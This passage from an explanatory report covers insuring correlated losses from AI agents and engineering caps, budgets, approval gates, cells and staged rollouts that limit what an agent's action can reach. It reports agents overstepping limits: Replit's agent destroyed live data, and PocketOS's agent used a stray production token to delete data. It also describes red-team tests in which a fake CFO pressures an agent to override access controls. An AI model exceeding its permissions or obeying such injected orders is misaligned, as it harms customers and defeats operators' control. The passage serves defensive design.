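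The report describes a disaster that causes about $100bn of direct damage and reduces US output by several trillion dollars over five years. Rosanes points out that this is a scenario, not a forecast. Most of the damage would come after the disaster, as insurers suddenly withdrew cover, businesses stopped adopting AI, and investors lost confidence. The report supports the scenario by analogy with the attacks of 11 September 2001 and with two hypothetical cyber disasters that Cambridge researchers modelled in 2014 and 2015, one of them jointly with Lloyd's.

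The 2001 attacks are better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the loss. According to Trout and colleagues, losses of life and property came to about $56bn in today's money, and lost output brought the total to about $150bn, or 2.7 times as much. Going from $100bn to several trillion requires a factor of 20 or more. That larger multiple has to come from the cyber scenarios, which are hypothetical, or from differences between AI and terrorism. Trout and colleagues argue that spending on AI has become a main source of US growth, so a loss of confidence in it could do more harm. This is a fair point, but it makes the scenario as much about an investment bubble as about agents.

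Critics object that AIUC profits if people believe the warnings. Fortune (2025) described AIUC's business as insurance, audits and certification for AI agents, which is roughly what the report recommends. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* relays a view from within the industry that the warnings are overblown and meant to sell AI cover. A note to the report's comparison of safety standards, one of which AIUC sells, discloses that the lead author and two others work for AIUC. The report also states that being listed as an author doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

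The conflict of interest matters most where the evidence is AIUC's own. The company estimates that good insurance could be worth some $200bn to the US economy over a decade. It took an International Monetary Fund forecast, changed the country's AI readiness score from 0.77 to 0.71 in one case and 0.79 in another, and assumed the whole difference depended on insurers. The IMF's forecast does not link those changes to insurance. By contrast, anyone can check without relying on AIUC that the model market is concentrated and that insurers are filing exclusions.

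### How the report would price accumulation

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers share incident data, agree on standards and policy wording, test agents before covering them, and monitor them afterwards. They want cover for large businesses to reach billions of dollars by 2030, compared with a current maximum of about $50m for a standalone AI policy. Their suggested premium is

(severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

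Insurers would estimate severity, or how bad a failure could be, partly from tests in which specialists try to break the agent. Until there is enough claims data, they would estimate probability from trials of how often the agent fails under normal working conditions. Exposure would depend on how much the firm uses the agent. The system term adjusts for safeguards, and the sector term adjusts for how dangerous the industry is. The loading is an extra charge for losses that could hit many policyholders together.

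For the 100,000 firms, the other terms give the same expected loss of £1,000 per firm whether the losses are independent or simultaneous, so the loading has to account for the entire difference between the two cases. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the loading is also the most uncertain term and the one where the usual statistical methods help least.

Insurers would reduce the uncertainty by mapping which firms depend on which models, cloud companies and tools, and working through disaster scenarios. Each scenario should include the largest probable loss and the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years. The second figure can mislead. If a shared fault has a 0.1% chance of hitting all 100,000 firms in a given year, the 1-in-250-year loss is zero, because the fault is rarer than that. If each firm faces the same chance independently, the figure is nearly £130m. An insurer using only this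 measure would judge the shared risk to be safer, even though it can cost £100bn.

Some of this modelling has started. *AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum), a report by the risk-modelling company CyberCube, sorts AI losses into six families of events so that insurers can work out which policies each would affect. The Edinburgh Futures Institute still describes silent AI cover as a "largely unmodeled aggregation exposure".

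### Exclusions and new cover

Insurers have faced this problem before with cyber risk. The 2017 NotPetya malware attack led to claims under policies that never mentioned malware, and Lloyd's then pressed insurers to state explicitly whether they covered cyber losses, as Leung and colleagues recount. Policies are now becoming explicit about AI in the same way, but faster.

Since January 2026, standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts policy wording for much of the US market, have let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The forms' definition covers any machine-learning system that creates content or responses, including code, so it seems to include an agent that writes a database command. Several insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Cincinnati Financial, have filed their own exclusions. US regulators have approved over 80% of such filings,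 according to Trout and colleagues.

The ISO forms may matter less for aggregation risk than the attention to them suggests. They exclude bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, as Rosanes explains. The fee command injures nobody and damages no physical property, so a general liability policy probably wouldn't have paid for it anyway. The firm would claim on its cyber or professional liability policies, where exclusions would hurt it much more. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's note to policyholders, warns that insurers are narrowing these policies one by one. A firm could have several policies, none of which covers the whole loss.

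Chubb has reportedly chosen to exclude widespread events, which suits the problem better than excluding AI altogether because it removes the losses that pooling can't handle and keeps cover for a mistake confined to one firm. A lot depends on how the policy defines "widespread". The fee command affected two million people but only one policyholder, so an insurer worried about accumulation has no particular reason to exclude it. Chubb's guide for buyers, *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, describes AI as multiplying existing risks and predicts that most incidents will look like familiar claims for fraud, privacy breaches or negligent advice.

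Trout and colleagues recommend a related exclusion for losses caused by a failure in the underlying model. This would protect insurers from a fault at one of the three big providers, but it would be difficult to apply. When an agent leaves out a condition, the model has made an error, but the firm has also given the agent a credential that could change every account. The insurer would blame the model, and the firm would argue that it had configured the agent badly. Settling the dispute might require running the same prompt on the bare model and checking the logs of every tool the agent used. Trout and colleagues concede that without those logs, the exclusion only moves the uncertainty from writing the contract to settling the claim.

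Other insurers are adding explicit AI cover. CFC has added it to existing professional and cyber policies, and Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises* reports that the amount of cover available is still limited. Low demand doesn't seem to be the reason. In a 2025 survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, an insurers' research body, over 90% wanted cover for generative AI. Survey answers don't commit anyone to buy, but about two-thirds also said they would pay at least 10% more for it.

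Insurers can pass part of a large loss to reinsurers, and in cyber insurance they pay reinsurers about half of their premiums to do so. Reinsurance works well for natural disasters because a hurricane in Florida doesn't make an earthquake in Japan more likely. A fault in a widely used model could cause claims in both places at the same time. The reinsurer would then face simultaneous losses just as the insurer does, but on a larger scale.

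### Who would pay for the largest losses

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could provide limited cover for disasters costing up to about $50bn and almost none for larger ones. They compare the smaller disasters to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a security company's faulty update disabled computers around the world and cost the US tens of billions of dollars.

Investors could take some of the larger losses through catastrophe bonds, which pay a high rate of interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. These bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cyber market and are expensive because investors must put up the full amount in advance. AI developers could also form a mutual, an insurer that they own together, as US nuclear operators did. Each member would have a reason to monitor the others' safety, which would probably be the mutual's main benefit, because a handful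 of members all building similar models would pool very little independent risk.

The remaining option is for the government to cover the largest losses. For US nuclear power, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500m of an accident, the industry jointly covers about the next $13bn, and the government backs the rest. Supporters of a similar backstop for AI argue that insurers will offer more cover if they know the most they can lose. After the September 11 attacks, insurers facing more than $40bn in claims restricted terrorism cover, and a federal backstop brought them back. The government would probably also step in after an AI disaster even if it hadn't promised to. If it agrees the terms beforehand, it can charge for the promise and require safety measures.

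The main argument against a backstop is that people take less care when someone else bears the worst losses. Trout and colleagues describe the terrorism scheme as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has had this effect. The effect may be stronger for AI, because a developer can change how risky its product is, whereas the owner of an office tower has little control over terrorists. Making the industry pay a large share first, as in the nuclear scheme, reduces this problem but does not remove it. Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* instead starts with strict liability for some AI harms (the developer or user pays even if it was not careless) and compulsory insurance for some uses. That would strengthen the incentive to take care. But if insurers exclude widespread events at the same time, firms could be legally required to buy cover that nobody sells, and the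 pressure for a backstop would return.

No publicly known loss from a single agent action comes near the level at which a backstop would pay. A company in PocketOS's position would have to rely on its own insurance policies, subject to any exclusions, and on limits on what its agent could delete.

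## Limits enforced when the agent acts

A firm can limit how many accounts its agent changes at once by putting software between the model and the database. If the limit is 100 and a command would change 101 accounts, the software rejects the command, regardless of why the model sent it. If the firm only stated the limit in the instructions that come with every task, the model would probably comply most of the time. But it processes those instructions as text, along with customers' emails, database results and everything else in its context, and nothing would block a larger command if it sent one.

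### How well instructions work

In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) compared the two approaches. He assembled 507 tools modelled on services such as Stripe and GitHub, and gave each a label such as payments or analytics. He then wrote 200 tasks that tempted an agent with permission for one kind of tool to use another. In one, a user claiming to be the chief financial officer orders an analytics agent to override the access controls and pay an urgent $5,000 refund. Other tasks named the forbidden operation outright, hinted at it, or led up to it with a harmless request. Each time, the model had to pick one tool from a list of between 71 and 182.

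The table shows how often each model picked a forbidden tool.

| Model | No instructions about permissions | Prompt lists the permitted tools and forbids the rest | Software removes forbidden tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

*Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) cites Uppala's range of 48.5% to 68.5% as the rate at which models chose forbidden tools under "prompt-only control", but the models in that condition had no instructions about permissions. With such instructions, the range was 4.0% to 37.0%. The error may come from Uppala's abstract, which says that models chose forbidden tools in 48–68% of cases "even when explicitly instructed not to".

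The zeros follow from the design, because a model can't call a tool it isn't shown, and Uppala's software checked each call again in case injected text had named a hidden tool. The other figures may be too high for ordinary use, since the models were not free to decline. In a follow-up test where they could decline and only the prompt restricted them, Haiku made no call for 99% of the requests that its permitted tools couldn't satisfy, compared with 13% for Llama. All three models are small, and larger ones may comply with the prompt more often.

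Instructions are still worth writing. Lee and Lee cite OpenAI's finding, made after the Hugging Face attack, that the normal system prompt and surrounding software can reduce its agents' measured tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But a lower rate is less reassuring when one failure can affect everybody, as with the missing condition.

Removing tools also leaves a gap, because it controls which tools the agent can use but not how much one call can change. The agent in the fee example was allowed to use the database. In Lee and Lee's tests with live models, filtering tools made almost no difference. Data leaked in 56 of 219 adversarial trials with instructions alone and in 54 of 219 with filtering, presumably through tools the agent was allowed to use.

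In one test, a gateway deleted protected fields from a tool's reply before the model saw it. The fields reached the model in none of 105 cases, compared with all 105 when the prompt only told the model how to treat them. The test's design made this difference almost certain, because an instruction can't keep out data the model has already received. In seven further cases, the sensitive values were outside the named fields, as a tax number typed into a comments box would be, and all seven reached the model. This kind of enforcement is therefore dependable only for data that someone has specified in advance.

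### What the credential allows

On each call, the system first checks the agent's credential, which limits what data the agent can access and what operations it can perform. These limits can be much tighter than most firms make them. When the customer with the $30 fee writes in, the firm could issue a credential that works only for her account and expires after ten minutes. In a database that enforces permissions row by row, the command with the missing condition would then change only her fee, because every other row would be out of scope.

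Another way to get this effect is to replace the general database tool with one that accepts only an account number and a new fee. The agent then cannot change many accounts in a single call.

These credentials don't prevent the agent from setting the wrong fee for the right customer. They also don't suit legitimately broad work, such as a yearly price change, because somebody has to grant wide access for it. The agent may also find a different credential that was left accessible, as happened at PocketOS.

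An agent's scope can also widen without anyone approving the change. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a gap in the Model Context Protocol. A program that connects to a tool server gets its list of tools from that server and typically shows the model all of them. Approving the server therefore means approving every tool it lists, including those it adds later. If a billing server adds a bulk-update tool, the agent may be able to change many records at once, even though the firm's list of approved servers hasn't changed.

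### A cap on each action

A per-action cap limits what one call can do within the agent's permissions. The software counts the records the command would affect, or does a trial run as BlastGuard does, and blocks the command if it exceeds the cap. A cap can also apply to money, such as a $200 limit on each refund.

Amazon added a limit of this kind to one of its tools after a human error. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business was investigating a slow billing system for S3, the company's storage service, on 28 February 2017. At 9:37am the engineer ran a command to remove a few servers, but entered one of the inputs incorrectly and removed many more than intended. Two other parts of S3 depended on those servers, including the index that records where every stored object is. Both needed a full restart, which Amazon had not done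 in its larger regions for many years. Customers in the region could not retrieve files until 12:26pm, and the service returned to normal at 1:54pm.

Amazon changed the tool so that it now removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would take part of the service below the minimum capacity it needs. A stricter identity check would not have helped, because the engineer was authorised to run the command and was following an established procedure.

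That second change is a floor, a minimum that must remain after any removal. Removing 50 servers may be safe when 500 are running and disastrous when 60 are, but a fixed cap of 50 would allow both. For an agent, a floor could be a rule that no deletion may leave a customer's data without at least one recent backup. Amazon wrote that its change would prevent an incorrect input from causing a similar event, which is plausible for that tool. Amazon also started checking its other tools for the same weakness.

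US stockbrokers with a direct connection to an exchange must enforce caps by law. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, adopted this requirement as rule 15c3-5 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). Before an order reaches the market, the broker's software must automatically reject it if it exceeds set limits on price or size, or if it would take the customer's total, or the broker's own, over a set threshold.

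One of the SEC's examples shows why a cap on size alone isn't enough. A trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 mistakenly enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a cap on value would treat them the same, and a cap on the number of shares would be more likely to block the correct one. A check against the current market price would catch the error. The firm in the fee example could likewise reject any new fee that is far from the listed price of the customer's plan.

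Some brokers have also excluded certain types of order from their checks, according to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulator. The equivalent in a database would be a cap that counts rows for `UPDATE` and `DELETE` but ignores `TRUNCATE`, which empties a whole table without selecting rows. The software also has to block the deletion of a storage volume unless it has a count of the customers who depend on it.

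### A budget across actions

A cap of 100 records per call still allows an agent that makes one call a second to change 360,000 records in an hour. A cumulative budget of 500 records an hour would stop the same agent after five such calls, or about five seconds.

The budget should always cover the previous 60 minutes rather than reset on the hour. Otherwise an agent could change 500 records just before eleven o'clock and another 500 just after.

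Knight Capital's failure in 2012 is a well-documented case of what happens without a working budget. Knight, a broker, handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied. One of Knight's programs split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the market. An old version of this program kept a running count of the shares bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using that version in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not retest the old code.

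In July 2012, a Knight technician installing new software missed one of eight servers. On the morning of 1 August, a setting intended to switch on the new software activated old code on that server. The old code no longer kept a running count of shares filled, so it kept sending orders for customers who already had their shares. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades, or about 19,000 per order. Knight was left with roughly $6.65bn of shares it had bought or sold by mistake, and lost over $460m.

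These trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a cap on order size would have done little. A budget would have mattered, and Knight had a similar limit of $2m on the account where the unwanted trades piled up. At an even pace, the trades would have passed that limit in about a second. But Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order, so it had much the same weakness as an instruction in a prompt. Knight's monitoring screen relied on people to watch it, lagged when trading was heavy, and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them.

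Rule 15c3-5 already required automatic limits, but that legal duty did not ensure that Knight, a large and experienced firm, had them. Knight paid $12m to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Why copies must share the budget

If each of an agent's 20 copies has a limit of 500 record changes an hour, together they can make 10,000. If the limit applies to each credential instead, an agent that finds a second credential doubles its limit. The safest place to count changes is therefore in the data store, where the count can include every change that any agent makes with any credential.

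Splitting the budget also works, but part of it may go unused. SEC staff explained in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a broker with a $1m limit for a customer and connections to five exchanges could set a limit of $200,000 at each. The broker could not then raise one limit even if the customer had left another unused. The staff added that a broker with separate control systems for different exchanges has to coordinate them. On the same principle, a firm could allow each of five copies of an agent 100 records an hour. A busy copy could then reach its limit while the others were idle, and the firm would have to divide the budget again if it started a sixth copy.

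A shared counter must handle copies of an agent that act at the same time. If the copies have changed 400 of the 500 records they are allowed, two of them could each check the counter, find that 100 remain, and change 100 more, bringing the total to 600. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, avoids this by reserving the most a call might use before sending it, then releasing whatever the call didn't use. If a call's outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, the full reservation counts as used. Each call also counts against the budgets of all the agents above the one that made it, so an agent can't get more by starting helpers. These budgets cover calls, data volumes and computing time, but the same method would work for limits on the number of customers affected.

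The SEC similarly requires brokers to count orders as they send them. It rejected a commenter's proposal to count only completed trades because exposure builds up too quickly in electronic markets, but it lets brokers discount orders that are unlikely to result in a trade. An agent's budget should likewise drop when the agent sends a call, since the confirmation may arrive late or never.

Who can change the limit also matters. Under rule 15c3-5, brokers must keep direct and exclusive control of their financial limits, because a customer who controlled them would be "policing itself". An agent that can edit the file containing its own budget has the same conflict. Indirect changes are harder to spot. Lee and Lee made 90 single edits to a data-sharing agreement, six of which changed only a field's stated sensitivity. All six changed what the agreement allowed, but an automatic check that compared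 the policy's wording before and after passed every one. An agent could similarly escape a budget by relabelling a customer table as test data.

A more ordinary problem is forgetting to reverse a temporary increase in a limit. FINRA's *Market Access* reports that some brokers had no procedure to prevent this. A firm that raises an agent's budget to move some data could easily leave it at the higher level for a year.

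Slow errors can stay below an hourly limit, as with the travel firm's weekly budget. At 500 records an hour, they could reach 12,000 records in a day. The SEC suggested that brokers set an early warning for when a customer approaches the limit. For an agent, an alert at 300 records might give somebody time to check the work before the limit stops it.

### Approval for rare, large actions

Some correct actions are large, such as a yearly price change, and a firm can't set every cap high enough to allow them. The usual solution is to send any action above a threshold to a person for approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an approval gate that first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and asks a human about the rest. Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether they can be reversed and how much damage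 they could do.

Approval limits what the agent can affect only if the reviewer can recognise a bad command, which is hard to do from the command's text. `UPDATE accounts SET monthly_fee = 12` looks correct but changes every account. The reviewer should see how many customers the command affects, the request that led to it, and a sample of the changes. Most people would notice the mistake if they saw "One customer asked for a correction; this changes 2,000,000 accounts", or a sample row in which a fee falls from $200 to $12. These figures should come from the software that counts the records, because the agent's own summary may repeat its mistake.

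A random sample works well for finding errors that affect many rows. If half the rows are wrong, a random sample of 20 will almost certainly include an error, but if only 1% are wrong, it will include none about 82% of the time. Showing the largest changes as well as random ones therefore helps.

The main objection to approval requests is that people stop reading them. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) note in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that a single coding task can trigger dozens of requests, and that users become "OK-button machines". They compare this to earlier research on web browsers, which found that people clicked through more than 90% of certain security warnings. The comparison is reasonable, but the evidence is about browsers, and someone who wants to read a web page has less reason to be careful than an employee responsible for two million accounts.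 Users who tire of approving requests can often click "always allow", which permanently removes the check.

Lawyers and insurers have similar doubts. *Governing The Agents We Build And Defending Against The Ones We Don’t* (Legal 500, 2026), an account of a discussion among companies' chief lawyers, concludes that it becomes less practical for a person to approve every action as agents carry out longer tasks. It recommends fixed checkpoints, with a limited scope at each step. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reported in November that the insurance broker Lockton expects human safeguards to become less effective as transactions become autonomous, and that insurers could change their underwriting and prices as a result. This warning concerns where the market may go and does not measure how often reviewers fail.

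These criticisms are strongest against requiring approval for every call. If an agent makes 2,000 calls a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the work takes almost 17 hours. If only two of those calls affect more than 100 customers, the reviewer can spend ten minutes on each and has no reason to approve it without looking. The caps and budget limit the damage from calls that nobody reviews. Approval for rare, large actions seems worth keeping even if Lockton is right about routine ones. However, a firm that relies on it shouldn't expect much credit from an insurer.

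It is still unclear how well human approval works. Lee and Lee, who rely on it for changes to data-sharing policies, estimated that a central team would need one approver for every 20 to 138 participating organisations, but they did not measure how often an approver would catch a harmful change. Splitting a large change into small calls would avoid a per-call review threshold, just as it avoids a per-call cap, so the running total should trigger a review too.

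### Delay and reversal

An approved command may still be wrong, but for some actions a firm can allow time to catch the mistake. With delayed deletion, the database marks a record as deleted and hides it, but removes the data only after a set period. Railway, for example, keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. For overwritten values, the database can keep the old version, which would have let the firm in the fee example restore every fee from its own records. A firm can also hold emails in an outbox for ten minutes and refunds until an evening batch.

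A delay before an action becomes permanent does not reduce how many customers or records it affects. If an agent deletes 5,000 bookings, 5,000 customers lose access to them immediately, but the firm can restore them during the delay. The delay limits how long the harm lasts only if somebody notices the error before the delay ends. A wrong fee that customers first see on a monthly bill would go unnoticed until weeks after a 48-hour window had closed. An agent with permission to empty the recycle bin can also make deletions permanent before the delay ends.

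Once other programs have reacted to an action, the firm also needs a second action to compensate for it, such as a credit note for an invoice already sent. Huang and Zhou mention a pattern from older software in which every step of a long task has a compensating step ready in advance. This works fairly well for payments, but no step can compensate for a disclosure of medical records.

Software can use reversibility to decide which actions need human review. In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, the system simulates each proposed repair and estimates its confidence that the repair can be undone. Repairs that reach a set confidence threshold run automatically, and a human reviews the rest. This is a sensible way to save reviewers' time, but it depends on the simulation. A simulation that omits the nightly invoices would rate a fee change as easy to undo.

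### Automatic stops

An automatic stop halts the agent when something looks wrong, even if the agent is within its budget. This limits how long a fault can continue. If the agent changes 100 records per call and makes one call a second, a stop that takes effect after 30 seconds lets 3,000 records change. The stop cannot limit how many records a single bulk command changes.

The hard part of an automatic stop is choosing what should trigger it. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving its program with the orders entering it. Since 212 orders went in and millions came out, such a comparison would have revealed the fault almost immediately. The firm in the fee example could compare the number of accounts its agent changes with the number of customers who have written in. If five customers have written in and the agent has changed 5,000 accounts, the check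 should stop it. This check would miss an agent that has misread the refund policy, because the agent would still make only one refund per request.

Knight also shows what happens when a firm receives warnings of an error but has no automatic stop for it. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, staff tried to find the fault while the program kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse. Knight had automatic shutdowns only for certain strategies of one trading group.

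Stopping one agent may not be enough if others have already used its output. *Airlock* gives an example in which an agent produces a wrong result and another team's agent uses it to control a device. Shutting down the first agent leaves the second one acting on the wrong result. The stop also has to cover the second agent's affected task while letting its unaffected tasks continue, which requires a record of which agent used whose output.

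Stopping an agent can itself cause harm. If a stop interrupts a correct price change halfway, 200,000 customers pay the new price and 200,000 pay the old one until someone corrects the mismatch. The stop also has to work when other systems have failed. During the 2017 outage, Amazon couldn't update its public status page for two hours because the page's control panel depended on the storage service that had failed. A stop button might similarly fail if it needs the same database the agent is damaging.

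### What current products let an operator limit

Wang, Li and Tian examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. In 16, users can configure the agent's scope, such as which folders or network addresses it may use. Fifteen ask for approval while the agent works, and 14 accept written policies. These policies are usually plain-language files that the model reads but may not follow. Cursor, the agent in the PocketOS case, has a file of this type. The study has no category for limits on how many records or customers an action can affect.

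*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes finer controls for Anthropic's coding agent. An organisation can fix the list of tool servers that may load, or filter the servers users add. A filter entry that identifies a server only by name is not a security control, and some built-in servers bypass the list of permitted servers. The organisation can also control individual tools for certain connectors.

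The running totals now available mostly track the cost of using the model. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets for tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Amazon's Bedrock service can cut off access when a session exceeds a set budget. Amazon's servers enforce that limit, so a faulty program on the customer's side can't bypass it. But Bedrock can't set separate budgets for several agents in one session or add up spending across providers.

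The table applies these settings to the fee command.

| What the operator can limit | Example | Would it stop the fee command? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool servers | Claude Code's list of permitted servers | No, if the list includes the database's server |
| Individual tools | Claude's controls for some connectors | Only by removing the tool the agent needs |
| Folders and network addresses | OpenAI's Codex, which can run without network access | Only by cutting off the database |
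| Length of the model's output per call | Providers' token limits | No, the command is one short line |
| Total spending | Bedrock's session budgets | No, the command costs almost nothing |

A firm that wants to cap how many customers an agent can affect will probably have to build the cap itself, either in the database or in a gateway in front of it. A gateway is easier to add because it needs no change to the database and can serve several systems. But it checks only the calls that go through it, and the agent at PocketOS sent its request directly to Railway. If the agent can find a credential that works without the gateway, the cap has to be in the database.

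## Dividing systems so that an action reaches only part of them

Suppose a firm has one million customers and wants no command to change more than 50,000 accounts. It could set a cap that blocks larger commands, but if the software that counts the accounts ignores `TRUNCATE`, the agent can still empty the whole table. The firm could instead divide its customers evenly among 20 separate databases and give the agent a credential that works in only one of them. The agent then can't reach more than 50,000 accounts, even with a command that nobody anticipated when writing the checks.

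Division does not stop a wrong command from running inside the agent's own database, where a command without the condition would still set a $12 fee for all 50,000 customers. A cap of 100 accounts per call is therefore still useful there, and the division limits the damage if the cap fails.

### Tenants, environments and cells

Many platforms keep all their tenants' data in the same tables, with a column showing which tenant owns each row. Every command must specify the right tenant, and one that omits it affects the others too, unless the database itself enforces the separation. A stronger arrangement gives each tenant its own database and a credential that works only for that database. If PocketOS had kept each rental firm's data on a separate volume, the agent's single request would have deleted only one firm's bookings, although further requests with the same token could have deleted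 the rest.

Separating test systems from live ones protects customers while an agent is developing software. Replit's agent destroyed live data because the test and live versions of the app shared a database. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the token its agent found also worked in production. Test and live systems therefore need separate credentials as well as separate data. A test database should also contain invented customer records, since an agent that leaks a copy of real records does the same harm as one that leaks the originals.

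A tenant may have millions of customers, like the firm in the fee example, and cells divide them further. Each cell is a separate copy of a service that holds only some of the customers. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023) compares cells to the watertight compartments of a ship. A thin layer of software called a router uses information in each request, such as the customer's number, to send it to the right cell. Ideally the cells share no databases or storage, and AWS encourages a separate cloud account for each cell.

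With one million users in 20 equal cells, an action confined to one cell reaches at most 50,000 users. With 100 cells, it reaches at most 10,000. The largest customer limits how small the cells can be. If one client firm accounts for 80,000 of the million users, then with 20 cells it needs a larger cell or must be split across two. AWS suggests giving such a customer a dedicated cell, and reports that a surprising number of customers will pay for one.

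AWS argues that small cells fail less often and recover faster, partly because engineers can test a cell at its full size. This is its reply to the objection that a service with *n* cells should have *n* times as many failures, each affecting 1/*n* of the customers, leaving the total impact unchanged.

Dividing customers into cells reduces the average loss from an agent's mistakes as well as the worst loss, as long as each task gets a credential for only one cell. The number of mistakes depends mostly on how many requests the agent handles, and dividing the customers doesn't add any requests. If the agent leaves out a condition when changing fees once in two million requests, it will do so equally often with 20 cells, but each mistake will change a twentieth as many fees.

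### Shuffle sharding

When a group of customers shares servers, one customer's agent might get stuck in a retry loop, flood the servers with requests and slow them down for the whole group. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* describes a way to make such groups overlap so that few customers lose all their servers at once.

Its example has eight servers. If the operator divides them into four fixed pairs and assigns each customer to a pair, trouble with one customer can take down a quarter of the service. But eight servers taken two at a time give 28 different pairs:

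(8 × 7) ÷ 2 = 28

Suppose 2,800 customers are spread evenly over these pairs, and a customer on servers 1 and 4 causes both to fail. Only the 100 customers with exactly that pair, or one in 28, lose service completely. Another 1,200 lose one of their two servers, and the remaining 1,500 lose neither. The 1,200 can carry on only if their software tries the other server when the first doesn't answer.

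More servers make overlap much rarer. Route 53, Amazon's service for looking up web addresses, has 2,048 virtual servers and assigns four to each domain, which allows about 730 billion combinations. Amazon can therefore ensure that no two domains share more than two servers. It invented the method to withstand attacks that flood a domain with traffic, and says the method usually costs nothing extra.

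Shuffle sharding is a good defence against an agent that overloads a service, but fixed cells are better against one that reads or changes the wrong records. Trying another server doesn't undo a disclosure. If each of the eight servers stores its customers' records, an agent that copies everything from servers 1 and 4 discloses the data of every customer assigned to either one. Those customers account for 13 of the 28 pairs, or 46% of all customers, compared with 25% under fixed pairs.

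### Releasing a change in stages

Some changes, such as a yearly price rise or a new version of the agent's instructions, eventually have to reach everyone. The firm can still make them gradually, to 1% of customers, then 10%, then 50%, then all, checking the results at each stage and stopping if it finds an error.

This works only if errors appear before the next stage begins. Suppose the firm has one million customers and starts a new stage every hour. The table shows how many customers a faulty change reaches, depending on how long the error takes to appear.

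| Time until someone notices | Stage by then | Customers affected |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1% | 10,000 |
| 90 minutes | 10% | 100,000 |
| 2½ hours | 50% | 500,000 |
| More than 3 hours | All | 1,000,000 |

A wrong price that customers first see on a monthly bill would pass through all four stages on the first morning. To catch it between stages, the firm would have to make each stage last a month or find the error sooner, for instance by producing draft bills for the first 1% of customers and checking them the same day.

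In *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety*, Brooker (2022) argues that the wait between deployment steps should depend on how long it takes to detect and react to real problems. He draws on his experience as an engineer at Amazon's cloud business but writes in a personal capacity. Hours are an imperfect measure because faults usually appear when the system does work, so a change that nobody uses overnight has not been tested by morning. Counting requests is also imperfect, because customers do different things at different times of the week or year.

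Rare errors can also go undetected in a small stage. If a change goes wrong for one customer in 5,000, a random group of 10,000 would contain two such customers on average, but about 14% of such groups would contain none.

Stopping doesn't repair damage already done. Brooker points out that restoring the old version won't fix data that the new one has corrupted, lost or leaked. Staging reduces the number of fees the firm has to correct from a million to 10,000.

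### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike makes software that runs deep inside Windows and looks for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, in an incident that did not involve an AI agent, it sent out a small file describing new behaviour to look for. More than 8 million Windows systems then began restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

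CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch in the number of inputs. The definition for this type of file listed 21, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it. The July file required a particular value, so the software tried to read the missing input, went past the end of its list in memory and crashed Windows. An automatic check had approved the file because the check used the definition with 21 inputs.

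The company had reasons to trust the file. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that this type of file had passed a stress test in March and that four earlier releases had worked as expected. CrowdStrike also released new versions of the software in stages, first to its own computers and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it did not stage the release of the files that told the software what to look for.

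CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which helped only the computers that had not yet received it. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were online.

A first stage would very probably have caught this error, because computers crashed as soon as Windows next reported a certain kind of message between programs. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those 8 million computers and waited an hour, about 80,000 would have crashed. Thousands of computers going offline is hard to miss, but a faulty file that made the software overlook one kind of attack might have passed every stage.

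After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing these files to a small trial group first and then to successively wider groups, waiting between stages to collect data. It also let customers choose when and where to install the files. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that customers can now set different schedules for test systems, workstations and critical machines, or lock a machine to one version of the files. A locked machine does not receive detections for new attacks.

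### Actions that cross the divisions

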